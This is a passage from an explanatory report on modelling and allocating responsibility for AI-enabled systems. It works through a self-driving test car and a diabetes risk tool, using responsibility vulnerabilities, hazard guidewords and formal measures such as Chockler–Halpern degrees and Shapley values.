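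3. The safety driver uses the collision warning*. No arrow runs directly between the driver and the warning system, so the warning is their only connection.
4. The driver is (task) role-responsible for "reacting to the warning". A second arrow, marked "legal duty", leads to "driving with reasonable care". The driver has this duty whether or not a warning sounds, and must also brake for a pedestrian whom the system has missed.
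5. The company is (task) role-responsible for "deciding whether automatic emergency braking stays on". It also has a moral duty, and probably a legal one, to protect other road users.
6. The company's decision is associated with the braking, which the team draws as a resource. If the braking relied on machine learning, the team could draw it as a second AI actor with a task of its own.
7. The driver is subordinate to the company. In their model of the Tempe crash, Ryan and colleagues drew a similar link because Uber could reprimand a driver who was not paying attention.

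For the sixth link, the driver needs to know whether the braking is on. If the company has no way of telling the driver, the team should add one, such as a notice on the dashboard, and draw it as another resource that the driver uses.

The team then traces the model back to development. The developer has the task of building the warning system using training data. The company has to assess the risks of the test drives, train the driver and check that the driver stays attentive. Ryan and colleagues included similar tasks for Uber in their model. They also made Uber subordinate to the federal regulator, although the regulator's rules let Uber decide whether to produce a safety assessment.

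The diagram now shows who has to do what and what each actor depends on. The notation has no symbols for "and" and "or", so the example needs a formula to show how the three safeguards combine.

### Four tests for each role

An actor can have a role it should not have been given. Porter and colleagues therefore propose four tests for a good role. The role should be clear, appropriate to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the actor's other tasks and duties.

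"Reacting to the warning" is unclear because it could mean braking, steering or switching off the automated driving, so the company should specify what the driver should do. A clear description is harder to write for a machine-learning component. *What's my role?* gives the example of a system that has to recognise British road signs in "typical weather and light conditions". Nobody can list every scene this covers, so the team may have to accept some vagueness and record it as a risk.

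Being appropriate to the context partly means putting effort where the risk is. Porter and colleagues mention a designer whose system only has to withstand extreme cold, and who should not have to do more work than that need justifies. A routine that suits the test car's driver on an empty track may not suit the same driver on a city street at night, where the company should expect to spend more on training and supervision.

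Whether an actor can fulfil a role depends on their abilities and the support available. Porter and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a person to take over an automated vehicle instantly. Before the company relies on the driver to react, it therefore has to find out how early the warning comes. If the warning typically leaves half a second, even an attentive driver cannot react in time. More training would not help much, so the company should keep the braking on or change the system.

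An actor's roles can conflict. Porter and colleagues give the example of an engineer whose orders to deliver on time clash with a duty to make the product safe. The test car's braking could create a similar conflict. In Tempe, Uber employees had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking to avoid possible interference with radar signals. A manager who has to keep the tests running smoothly has a reason to switch off the braking, and should not be the only person who decides about it. *What's my role?* cites a proposal by Dennis Thompson, who described the problem of many hands, to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. In the test-car company, a safety officer outside the test team could make the decision.

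These tests do not determine whether somebody has a role. A driver with an impossible task still has that task, but the diagram should lead the company to change the task before anyone blames the driver for failing.

### How far to extend the model

The second step of the procedure could continue indefinitely, because the warning system's developer bought software from suppliers, who used other people's code, and so on. *What's my role?* concedes that nobody can document every decision that might affect safety, and recommends modelling the key relationships. For the diabetes tool, Ryan and colleagues grouped the makers of the software tools together, but say they would draw a supplier separately if its role were more significant. Similarly, the test-car company could give a separate symbol to the supplier of the software that classifies pedestrians but not to the maker of the dashboard clock.

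The model's purpose also limits who belongs in it. Ryan and colleagues left the emergency services out of their Tempe model because the model was about preventing collisions, and those services respond after one has happened. They add that Uber's risk assessment should not have relied on a rescue. The patient appears in the diabetes model because patients answer questions during the consultation.

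The York researchers' first planned model of the Tempe test drives left out pedestrians because they had no task in the company's operation. Ryan and colleagues later included other road users, who have to follow the rules of the road and watch for collisions themselves. Including them seems better for the test car, since the company relies on other people to behave predictably and its model should show that. Neither version shows how to draw people who are affected by the system but have no role in it, such as taxi drivers who could lose their jobs.

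A team also has to decide whether to name an institution or a person. Porter and colleagues suggest starting with the institution if it is unclear who inside it acted or failed to act. Ryan and colleagues made Uber as a whole responsible for a just safety culture, in which staff can report mistakes without fear of unfair blame. They did this partly because the accident report named no individuals and partly because they see this as a collective duty. With only the company named, however, a reader cannot tell who inside it would have to explain a failure. Outsiders who reconstruct an accident may have no alternative, but the test-car company knows its own staff. It should name the post that decides about the braking, and use the company's symbol only for duties that its staff share.

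The label "1..N" marks an actor symbol that stands for many individuals whom the team cannot describe one by one. In the diabetes model, it marks the clinical staff who kept the patient records. They worked at different clinics, so no single institution could represent them. The label often indicates a problem of many hands, but not always. The other road users in the Tempe model are also labelled "1..N", yet investigators can usually identify the people in a particular crash. The label can also hide differences within a group. Some of those road users may be self-driving cars, which can have tasks but no legal duty to drive carefully. A team that expects the test car to meet many of them should draw them as a separate group of AI actors.

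## Checking the model for gaps before deployment

A planned model shows who should do what. Before the system goes into use, the team searches the diagram for responsibilities that someone might not carry out. Sommerville calls such a weak point a responsibility vulnerability, a state of the system in which an actor may fail to carry out a responsibility and the wider system may fail as a result.

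### Six vulnerabilities

Sommerville lists six kinds of vulnerability, which the test car can illustrate:

| Vulnerability | What is wrong | Sign | In the test car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | Nobody holds a critical responsibility, often because the designers thought only about normal operation | A task without an actor, or without an actor for exceptions | Nobody has to tell the driver that the braking is off |
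| Duplicated | Two actors each believe that they hold the same responsibility, and may interpret it differently | Tasks that overlap | Two managers both set the braking and undo each other's changes |
| Uncommunicated | A role carries a responsibility, but the person in the role does not know about it | Surprise when that person sees the diagram | The driver has never heard that the job includes checking the braking |
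| Misassigned | The holder lacks the competence or resources | The holder says so, or the task needs something the holder does not have | The driver has half a second to react to a warning |
| Overloaded | The holder could do each task, but not all of them | Many tasks for one actor once the team puts its diagrams together | The driver has to watch the road and type fault reports |
| Fragile | Nobody can take over if the holder is unavailable | A critical task with only one actor | The only manager who can switch the braking back on is on leave |

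A task without an actor is easy to spot, and software can find it automatically if the model is in a formal language. Duplication is harder to find because modellers rarely attach two actors to the same box. More often, two boxes with different names cover some of the same work, so the team also needs a description of what each responsibility involves. An uncommunicated responsibility looks normal in the diagram, and the team will discover it only when the people who hold the roles see the diagram. The test-car company should therefore invite its drivers to the review as well as its engineers and lawyers.

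Sommerville also gives ten questions for the review. Several concern what happens between people, such as how two people doing related tasks communicate, and who deals with something unusual when it happens. He says the questions have no right or wrong answers, but that asking them is likely to expose vulnerabilities.

A team may decide to accept a vulnerability. In Sommerville's example of an investment club, only the treasurer, Alan, manages the cash account, while Alan and the chairman, Bob, can both buy and sell shares. From the diagram, the members can see that they should ask who would look after the cash if Alan were away, and how Alan and Bob coordinate their trades. They may then decide that both risks are tolerable, rather than leaving the matter to chance.

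The team can find two more problems by comparing the diagram with the management structure. A person may have a responsibility without the authority to carry it out, like a manager who has to cut costs but has no say over staffing. Or a person's manager may want something different from whoever has authority over the task, as happened to the nurses who had to update the hospital's bed database. The test-car company would have the first problem if it made a safety officer responsible for safe drives but did not let the officer overrule the test manager about the braking.

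These checks are of little use if the diagram is inaccurate or out of date. Sommerville warns that some organisations would rather conceal who takes the blame for a failure, because this makes it easier to shift it to others. A team in such an organisation may produce a tidy diagram that omits the most important vulnerabilities.

### Hazard words and risk clauses

The six vulnerabilities mostly concern who holds a task. Engineers use guidewords to find out what could go wrong with the task itself. Guidewords come from hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), a method the chemical company ICI developed for its plants. Analysts combine each part of a process with a word such as "early", "never" or "too much", then ask what the consequences would be and how to prevent them. For example, "too much" might lead them to consider what happens if a valve lets too much of a chemical into a tank.

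Lock and colleagues considered HAZOP unsuitable for organisations in its original form, because it requires a complete description of low-level technical steps and cannot analyse human behaviour. They kept the idea of guidewords and chose six for responsibility models:

- **Early:** something happens before it is needed.
- **Late:** it happens after it is needed.
- **Never:** it does not happen.
- **Incapable:** it cannot happen, although somebody planned it.
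- **Insufficient:** it happens at the wrong level.
- **Impaired:** it happens in the wrong way.

The analysts record each problem in a "risk clause" with six fields. For the test car, one clause might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The collision warning* |
| Hazard | Late |
| Condition | The software keeps reclassifying a pedestrian who is pushing a bicycle |
| Risk | Medium probability, high severity |
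| Consequences | The driver has too little time to brake |
| Recommended actions | Leave automatic emergency braking on; test the software on more pedestrians with bicycles |

If the warning could also be late for another reason, such as a dirty sensor, the analysts write a separate clause for it. They do not decide in the clause whether to carry out the recommended actions, because that also depends on money and politics.

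A clause can target an arrow as well as a box, so the analysts can record whether equipment was allocated late or used late. Suppose the driver should have a buzzer that sounds the warning. If the company installs it a week after the test drives begin, the clause belongs to the "has" arrow between the driver and the buzzer, and whoever had to supply the buzzer is accountable. If the buzzer is in the car but the driver leaves it switched off for the first hour, the clause belongs to the buzzer's own box, and the driver has to explain the delay. A single "buzzer late" entry would not distinguish these cases, and the driver might take the blame for the company's delay.

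### Overload in the Scottish election count

The 2007 Scottish election count also shows how overload can arise without anyone receiving a new duty. The counting machines referred doubtful ballots to people for adjudication. Council staff handled the easy cases. The returning officers, who were in charge of the count, and their deputies decided the rest in consultation with party officials.

Many ballots were doubtful only because the scanner picked up folds in the paper as stray lines. The council staff could see only parts of each ballot on their screens, so they often could not tell that a line was harmless and had to pass the ballot on. According to Lock and colleagues, the returning officers had broadly the same responsibilities as in a manual count but far more work. They had to move between jobs in different parts of the hall, which slowed the count in many places. In Edinburgh, the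 ballot database crashed because it could not keep up with the number of adjudications, and the count did not resume until the next day.

The party officials were overloaded too. They were supposed to watch the adjudication, but the operators became so practised that they dealt with a ballot about every two seconds. The software let the operators go back only one ballot, so an official who hesitated often lost the chance to object.

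Lock and colleagues believe that modelling would have revealed the returning officers' problem in advance, and that the officers should have delegated more. But a diagram of duties would have looked much the same for the manual count, so to predict the overload the team would also have had to estimate how many ballots would need adjudication. A team that checks for overload should count the arrows, but also ask how often each task comes up and whether several can come up at once. It should also ask why the work arises, because showing the council staff the whole ballot might have spared the returning officers many of their cases.

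### York's seven guidewords

*What's my role?* combines performance problems like those of Lock and colleagues with assignment problems like Sommerville's. Its seven guidewords apply to occurrences:

- **Insufficient or partial:** the actor does only part of what the task requires.
- **Misassigned:** the actor is the wrong one for the task.
- **Overloaded:** the actor has too many tasks, or tasks that are too burdensome.
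- **Duplicated or conflicting:** two or more actors do the same or similar things, and may get in each other's way.
- **Missing:** nobody does it.
- **Early, late or out of order:** the actor does it at the wrong time.
- **Incorrect:** the actor does it wrongly in some other way.

For technical problems with resources, the York researchers use ordinary HAZOP words. Their list of guidewords has no equivalent of "uncommunicated" or "fragile". A team using the list should add both, because it could otherwise overlook a driver who does not know about a duty or a manager who has no deputy.

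Ryan and colleagues then turn the planned model into one or more "analysed" models. They write the guideword in front of the thing that fails, as in "(Late) collision warning*", and reconsider the label on each arrow. A person's task may become causal responsibility, moral responsibility or legal liability, but an AI system's task can become only causal responsibility. An actor who did the job properly may keep the original label even if the outcome was bad. A late warning and a missing warning have different consequences, so each may need its own model.

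In the model of a late warning, the test car's warning system is a cause of the collision, and the driver is answerable for braking too late. The arrows show that the driver may become a liability sink, and the company can still change the design.

### The planned model of the diabetes tool

The York researchers tried the method on the diabetes tool, which they are developing. The tool rates a patient's risk of a complication within the next six months as high or low, and the clinician uses the rating as a second opinion and may disregard it. A patient wrongly rated as low risk may go without treatment, while one wrongly rated as high risk may receive unnecessary treatment, possibly with harmful side effects.

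The planned model follows the data from the clinics to the patient:

1. Clinical staff at many clinics maintain patient records, which make up the training database.
2. Software suppliers develop the tools for building the AI system.
3. The AI developer uses the database and the software tools to train and assure the system. Guidelines from NICE, a British body that advises on treatment, help to define high and low risk, and the health regulator approves the safety assessment.
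4. The AI system produces a prediction* and an explanation*. The explanation lists the facts about the patient that influenced the prediction most, such as body mass index (BMI).
5. The clinician considers both, along with the patient's records and answers, and decides on the treatment. The clinician also has a moral duty of care.

The team then applied the guidewords to each task. *What's my role?* gives seven of the results, which the table below summarises. The last column shows who would have to carry out the remedy.

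| Task | Guideword | Possible problem | Remedy | Extra work for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing software tools | Insufficient | Bugs in the tools affect the predictions | Assess the quality of the tools | Not settled |
| Maintaining the patient database | Insufficient | Missing data make predictions worse for some patients | Check the data and compensate where possible | AI developer |
| Training and assuring the AI | Insufficient | Predictions are inconsistent or misleading | Use the explanation; follow up patients | Clinician, at least partly |
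| Training and assuring the AI | Conflict | A wrong prediction affects the clinician's decision | As above, and put clinical expertise first | Clinician, at least partly |
| Training and assuring the AI | Conflict | A correct prediction contradicts the clinician | As above, and put clinical expertise first | Clinician, at least partly |
| Generating the explanation* | Insufficient | The explanation adds little | Talk to the patient; put clinical expertise first | Clinician |
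| Clinical decision and treatment | Incorrect | The patient gets the wrong treatment because of a wrong prediction | Talk to the patient; use the explanation; put clinical expertise first | Clinician |

The first row shows that nobody was assigned to assess the software tools. Assessing them is difficult because they are complex, their makers did not design them for safety-critical use, and the source code may be unavailable. Testing the finished system cannot find every bug either, because patients' data vary too much.

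The two rows about conflict have the same remedy, putting clinical expertise first, although the tool is wrong in one and right in the other. The clinician cannot know during the consultation which case it is. The remedy protects the patient from a wrong prediction, but it also means ignoring a correct one. To tell whether patients benefit overall, the team would need to know how often the tool and the clinicians are right.

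### Uneven training data

Ryan and colleagues concentrated on one weakness of the training database. Among the records that included the patient's background, about 20 came from less deprived patients for each one from a more deprived patient. They also report that about 15 per cent of the data were missing in one group and about 5 per cent in the other. They do not make clear which figure belongs to which group, but they state elsewhere that more deprived patients have more missing values, so the 15 per cent almost certainly refers to that group.

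The reasons are uncertain. Clinics may test and record differently, partly because of funding, and people in deprived areas may find it harder to get healthcare. In either case, the tool is trained on less data from these patients and is more likely to assess them wrongly. A missed heart attack is equally severe for everyone, but it is more likely for deprived patients, so their risk is higher.

An average can hide this. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the tool is wrong about 5 per cent of less deprived patients and 20 per cent of more deprived ones. If the test data have the same 20-to-1 imbalance, the overall error rate is

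(20 × 5% + 1 × 20%) / 21 ≈ 5.7%

A developer who looks only at this figure would hardly notice that the tool is four times as likely to be wrong about a deprived patient.

In an earlier study of the same tool, *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) applied guidewords directly to the data. Their dataset had more than 42,000 rows, each for one patient visit, and over 14,000 kinds of clinical record. They could not analyse every kind, so they selected 20 and examined BMI most closely, because it had the greatest influence on predictions of high blood pressure. They used "no" to consider an ethnic group that was absent from the data, "part of" for missing BMI values, "more" for an excess of patients with high BMI, and "early" for values that were out of date by the time of the diagnosis.

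Developers often fill in missing values with plausible ones, which is called imputation. The simplest way is to insert the average, but this can distort the results for patients who are far from average. Ryan Conmy and colleagues instead used bag imputation, which uses machine learning to predict each missing value from the rest of the data. But their clinical expert pointed out that a missing value can itself be a sign of trouble, for example if a patient missed an appointment because of another illness. Once the value is filled in, the model may not be able to use that clue.

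### The revised model

Somebody has to deal with the uneven data, and the planned model includes two candidates. The clinical staff are the obvious source of the missing values, but a single missed entry has almost no effect on the database. Ryan and colleagues compare this to what philosophers call the problem of insignificant hands, in which no individual makes much difference but many together do. The staff were also keeping records to treat their patients, not to train an AI system. The developers reused existing records, so nobody had the task of collecting training data.

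Ryan and colleagues therefore added a task, "compensation for bias", and assigned it to the AI developer, who has the skills to impute missing data. This is a sensible choice, since the developer, unlike any single clinic, can see the whole database. Imputation may help with the 15 per cent of missing values, but it does little about the 20-to-1 imbalance because it does not add any patients. To reduce the imbalance, the developer would have to choose the training samples differently or obtain more records from deprived areas.

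The revised model then shows what happens if the developer only partly succeeds:

1. The staff's record-keeping is partial, so the training database is biased.
2. The developer compensates for only part of the bias, so the training and assurance of the AI are insufficient.
3. The AI system predicts the opposite of the patient's true risk.
4. The clinician makes an incorrect decision about the treatment.

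The AI system is only a cause. The developer is answerable for the insufficient training but may be able to justify it. A developer who reduced the bias as far as possible, and told the regulator and the clinicians how much remained, has fulfilled the task. The record of this work can also be used as evidence in the safety case.

The clinician is answerable for the wrong treatment and may face civil liability. *What's my role?*, the earlier of the two York papers, divided moral responsibility less evenly. The developer's failure was attributable to the developer, but the clinician was the one likely to be held accountable, and so to deserve blame. In the version by Ryan and colleagues, the developer and the clinician both have to give reasons.

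The model shows a possible path from the database to the patient, but it cannot prove that biased data caused a particular mistake. Ryan and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain of this link, because the AI system is too opaque.

### More work and risk for the clinician

The clinician has to do at least some of the extra work in five of the guideword table's seven rows. Similarly, talking to the patient is among the remedies for all six problems in the published extract of the BMI data study. Each remedy is reasonable, but together they require the clinician to question the patient more closely, study the explanation and decide whether to trust the prediction. *What's my role?* acknowledges that this could overload the clinician and lengthen consultations, and that the tool may increase the clinician's burden of risk instead of reducing it.

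The explanation may not help much either. The same facts can have a similar influence on high-risk and low-risk predictions, and a clinician who finds the explanation ambiguous may ignore it. Ryan Conmy and colleagues also suggest showing the clinician similar patients from the training data, but this would require anonymising the records, which might make them less useful.

Ryan and colleagues think the revised model helps clinicians, because a clinician who knows about the uneven data has grounds to question a prediction for a deprived patient and can justify overruling it. This helps, but the clinician still does not know which predictions are wrong, and will now find it harder to explain trusting one that was. The team should therefore apply "overloaded" again after adding the remedies. For example, the developer could make the tool withhold a prediction if too many of the patient's values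 are missing. That would spare the clinician some doubtful predictions, but the tool would help deprived patients less often.

### Whether every gap needs closing

Searching for gaps assumes that they are bad, which Munch, Mainz and Bjerring disputed in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). According to *What's my role?*, they argue that a responsibility gap can be good because it spares individuals unfair blame, and that handing a decision to an AI system can relieve people of the burden of making it.

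Ryan and colleagues reply that they want to close gaps to keep people out of situations where they could be unfairly blamed, and to learn from mistakes so that they do not happen again, not to punish anyone. Porter and colleagues add that victims need to know who is responsible if they are to obtain justice and compensation.

The York reply is convincing about tasks. Nobody gains if no one checks the training data, and the clinician in the diabetes example is not relieved of any burden, because they still make the decision and have more to consider. Munch and colleagues have a stronger point about blame. If a team closes every gap by naming the nearest person, it creates liability sinks. Ryan and colleagues avoid this for the clinical staff by giving the developer a new task instead of blaming anyone for the incomplete records.

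In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. *What's my role?* cites Tigard but does not address his argument. Even if he is right, a hospital has to decide in advance who checks the data and who assesses the software tools. If it does not, people may still hold someone responsible after a patient is harmed, but that person will probably be the clinician who signed the prescription.

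## Calculating responsibility with formal models

The diagrams described so far are meant for human readers, who may draw different conclusions from the same diagram. If every box and arrow has an exact meaning, a computer can search the diagram for gaps and work out what would happen if an actor failed. Researchers have also used such "what if" calculations to express causal responsibility as a number.

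### Simpson's formal notation

Simpson reduced responsibility models to three kinds of element: responsibilities, actors and resources. An actor is a role, such as "head of security", and one person may fill several. A meta-model, which specifies what a valid diagram can contain, allows five relations between these elements:

- a responsibility produces a resource;
- a responsibility consumes a resource, meaning that nobody can complete it without that resource;
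- a responsibility requires another responsibility;
- a responsibility requires an actor, who takes part in the work;
- an actor holds a responsibility, and has to answer for it.

An actor cannot produce a resource directly, because the diagram should also show the duty behind it.

The relations "requires an actor" and "holds" replace the single "responsible for" arrow in the notation of Lock and colleagues. Simpson's example is a British government department. The minister holds the department's responsibilities and takes the public credit or blame, but the department can function without the minister. Its responsibilities require its most senior civil servant, without whom it cannot function properly.

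Delegation changes only who holds a responsibility. If the test-car company delegates the job of watching the road to a driver, the driver has to answer for it. In Sommerville's notation, the company would keep the consequential responsibility, whereas in Simpson's it may no longer have any link to the job. But the company usually still holds a larger responsibility, such as avoiding collisions, that requires the delegated one, so it depends on the driver. Dependencies like this can run through a long chain of resources and responsibilities, which makes them hard to spot by eye.

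By default, a responsibility needs everything that the diagram connects to it. For other cases, Simpson added a constraint language with "and" (&), "or" (||) and brackets. The York notation cannot express how the test car's safeguards combine, but two lines of this language can:

`Avoid collision:: Active braking Exists || React to warning Discharged`

`React to warning:: Driver Active & Collision warning Exists`

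The modeller can also rank the alternatives, for example to show that the driver is only a fallback for the braking.

The symbol `<?>` stands for anything the modeller does not know or cannot predict. Suppose the modeller adds `& <?>` to the second line because the road may be icy. The driver's reaction can still definitely fail, but even with an alert driver and a timely warning, the result is now only a "conditional success". Simpson's software, RESME, flags every such entry, but the analyst has to work out how the uncertainty affects the rest of the model.

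Simpson's models do not represent timing. An actor does something either eventually or never, so the modeller has to enter a warning that comes too late as a missing one. The software also treats a responsibility as discharged once everything it needs is available. A driver who is at the wheel but looking at a phone therefore counts as reacting, unless the modeller marks the driver as inactive.

### Five automatic checks

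The table below applies RESME's five checks to a small model of the test car. The company decides about the braking, the warning system monitors for collisions, and the driver reacts to the warning. All three tasks serve a fourth responsibility, "avoid collision", which the company holds.

| Check | Rule | Result for the test car |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Flags an actor whom more than four responsibilities require | No problem, but a driver with five tasks would trigger a warning |
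| Unassignment | Flags a responsibility that requires no actor, or a resource that no responsibility produces | Flags "avoid collision", which the company holds but no actor carries out directly |
| Reliance | Lists, for each actor, the other actors whom its responsibilities require, directly or through a chain | The driver relies on the warning system, and the company relies on both |
| Criticality | Counts the responsibilities that depend on an element, directly or through a chain | Warning system 3, company 2, driver 2 |
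| Discharge | Works out from the constraints which responsibilities the actors can complete | If the braking is off, "avoid collision" fails without the warning or the driver |

Simpson set the overload limit at four to avoid too many false alarms. An analyst can give a demanding responsibility more weight than a routine one.

The list of who relies on whom is most useful when the team compares it with the management structure. The test car's driver relies on the warning system but has no authority over the people who build it, so the driver may have to answer for a failure they could not prevent.

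The criticality score is misleading for the test car. The warning system gets the highest score because it is at the start of the longest chain, although the car does not need it if the braking is on. As Simpson describes the score, it counts connections and does not distinguish "and" from "or".

The discharge check does use the constraints. An analyst can disable any element with a double click and run the check again. The car avoids the collision in five of the eight possible combinations of the test car's safeguards, as expected. An analyst can also replay a known accident to see whether the model fails in the same way as the real system.

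RESME cannot find duplicated or uncommunicated responsibilities, so people still have to look for them. Its results also depend on how finely the modeller divides the work. Splitting one task into five can make an actor look overloaded even though the work is the same, so Simpson recommends using a similar level of detail throughout.

### Degrees of causal responsibility

The discharge check shows which failures together lead to a crash, but not how much each contributed. The York researchers' test for causal responsibility does not show this either, because it counts all three of the test car's failures as causes. Switching off the braking is enough for a crash when combined with either a late warning or a driver who does not react.

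To compare causes, researchers use a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables represent circumstances that the model does not explain, such as why the driver was distracted. The equations determine the values of all the other variables, which are called endogenous. For the test car, B, W and D are 1 if the safeguard works and 0 if it fails, and C is 1 if there is a collision:

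C = not (B or (W and D))

The equation also covers situations that did not occur. An analyst can set B to 1, leave W and D at 0, and calculate that there would have been no collision.

This is called the "but-for" test because the crash would not have happened but for the company's decision. The warning and the driver both fail this test, because correcting only one would have made no difference. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore proposed a broader definition, in which something is also a cause if the outcome would depend on it after certain other changes to the situation. Further conditions ensure that these changes do not prevent the outcome by themselves.

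Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this definition into a measure:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the cause became decisive. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of these voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

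In the test-car crash, the results are:

- **Braking:** switching it on would have been enough to avoid the crash, so k = 0 and the degree is 1.
- **Warning:** a timely warning would have helped only if the driver had also reacted, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2.
- **Driver:** a reaction would have helped only if the warning had also come in time, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2.

The degrees add up to 2, which is possible because the measure does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the causes.

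Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can also use the measure to assess fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 has no backup. If all the test car's safeguards work, each has a degree of 1/2 for avoiding the collision, because one other safeguard would have to fail before it became decisive. If the company switches off the braking, the degrees for the warning and the driver both rise to 1. The company could calculate this before the first test drive.

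There is some evidence that the measure reflects how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game that involved counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility to group members better than either a simple counterfactual model or a score based on how far each player's count was from the correct number. However, predicting people's judgements about a game does not show that the measure would assign responsibility fairly after a fatal crash.

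### Blame and what the actor knew

The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, whether or not the actor could have known it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. This is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that the actor considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability that the actor assigned to each situation.

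They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. After the prisoner's death, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thought he had a one-in-ten chance of holding the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

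Suppose the test-car company believed that the warning and the driver would prevent nine out of ten collisions without the braking. If an emergency then arises, the company's degree of blame for switching off the braking is 0.1, because it expected this decision to be decisive in only one case out of ten. But if its own test records showed that the warning and the driver would prevent only two out of ten collisions, its degree of blame is 0.8, based on what it should have known.

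Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction for a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect. The formula cannot determine whether to use the doctor's actual beliefs or the beliefs the doctor should have had, a question lawyers would argue about in court. The result is also not blame in the full moral sense, since the formula does not include the actor's intentions or the other options available.

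### Shares that add up to one

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's gain among its members. To apply it to responsibility, let v(S) be 1 if the actors in group S could have prevented the harm together, and 0 if they could not. With n actors, the share of actor i is

share(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of actors in it. An equivalent method is to let the actors join a group one at a time, in every possible order. An actor's share is the proportion of orders in which that actor's arrival first makes the group able to prevent the harm.

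The test car's three safeguards can be arranged in six orders. The braking makes the difference in the four orders where it comes first or second. In the two where it comes last, the warning and the driver can already prevent the crash, so the credit goes to whichever of them comes second. The shares are therefore 2/3 for the braking, 1/6 for the warning and 1/6 for the driver.

Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, obtain the same numbers for a railway example. Alice, Bob and Charlie control the switches on the way to a station and must keep a train away from one of the platforms. Alice can do this alone, whereas Bob and Charlie have to work together. Alice's share of the responsibility is 2/3, and Bob and Charlie have 1/6 each. These are forward shares, which cover everything the system could do. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann also calculate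 backward shares for a particular failure and use them to find the parts of a computer program that most influenced an error. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) extends the backward measure to requirements other than safety.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adds probabilities. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and collide because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would have had a 0.2 probability of failing to stop and the second 0.6. They would have collided only if both failed to stop, which has a probability of 0.12. The remaining 0.88 is the responsibility to be divided between the cars. The first gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had a better chance of preventing the collision.

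Under this method, the shares of responsibility in the test car depend on the driver's abilities. If a driver who gets a timely warning avoids a collision only 30 per cent of the time, the braking's share rises from 2/3 to 0.9, and the warning and the driver get 0.05 each.

These calculations become slow for large systems. *MACIE* (2025), which describes a method for explaining how groups of AI agents behave, notes that exact Shapley values require analyzing all 2^N groups of N actors. The test car has only eight groups, but a system with 30 actors has more than a billion. *MACIE* therefore estimates the values from a random sample of groups.

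### Why the two measures differ

Both measures rank the braking highest, but its score is twice the driver's in Chockler and Halpern's measure and four times the driver's in the Shapley calculation. The ratios differ because Chockler and Halpern's measure depends only on the smallest number of other changes needed to make a cause decisive. The driver needs one, the timely warning. The Shapley value depends on every group that the driver could join, and in most of them the driver makes no difference, either because the braking is already enough or because the warning is missing.

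The measures also treat additional causes differently. When a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner has a degree of 1 but a Shapley share of 1/6, because six voters divide the total. Chockler and Halpern's measure is therefore better for finding out whether a safeguard has a backup, while the Shapley value suits dividing something, such as the cost of compensation.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a total that satisfies a particular set of mathematical axioms. For example, two actors who contribute equally must get equal shares, and an actor who contributes nothing must get nothing. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which deals with responsibility for the answers to database queries, argues that these axioms are not enough to rule out other reasonable measures of responsibility, so the Shapley value is not the only correct one.

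Either way, the result depends on whether the driver would have braked after a timely warning, which investigators may find hard to determine. The table shows three possible crashes, all with the braking off. D now means that the driver would brake if warned in time.

| What happened | Chockler–Halpern degrees: braking, warning, driver | Shapley shares: braking, warning, driver |
|---|---|---|
| Warning late; driver would not have braked | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
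| Warning late; driver would have braked | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Warning in time; driver did not brake | 1, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

In both crashes with a late warning, investigators would see only that the driver did not brake. Video of the driver might help them distinguish the two. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann describe two ways of calculating backward shares without such evidence. The pessimistic version assumes that actors outside the group would have made things worse in situations that never arose, which gives the test car's driver a share of 1/6. The optimistic version assumes that they would have helped, which gives the driver a share of zero.

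### What a group could have prevented

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, also consider what the actors knew. They treat events as a game in which the players move in turn and may not see each other's moves, and define three kinds of responsibility for a group:

- **Forward:** the group could have ensured from the start that the harm would not happen.
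- **Strategic backward:** at some point in the actual events, the group could still have made sure of preventing the harm, given what its members knew.
- **Causal backward:** the group would have prevented the harm by acting differently while everyone else kept to their plans, even if nobody in the group knew this.

In each case, the group must not contain anyone who is unnecessary. An individual's share is again a Shapley value.

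In one example, four bystanders arrive in turn at a car accident with three victims, each of whom needs one helper. The first and third bystanders help, the second and fourth do not, and one victim dies. The fourth bystander has all the strategic responsibility, because only the fourth could be certain of making the difference. The second could still hope that the two people arriving later would help. If the analyst holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, either the second or the fourth could have saved the victim, so each has half the causal responsibility.

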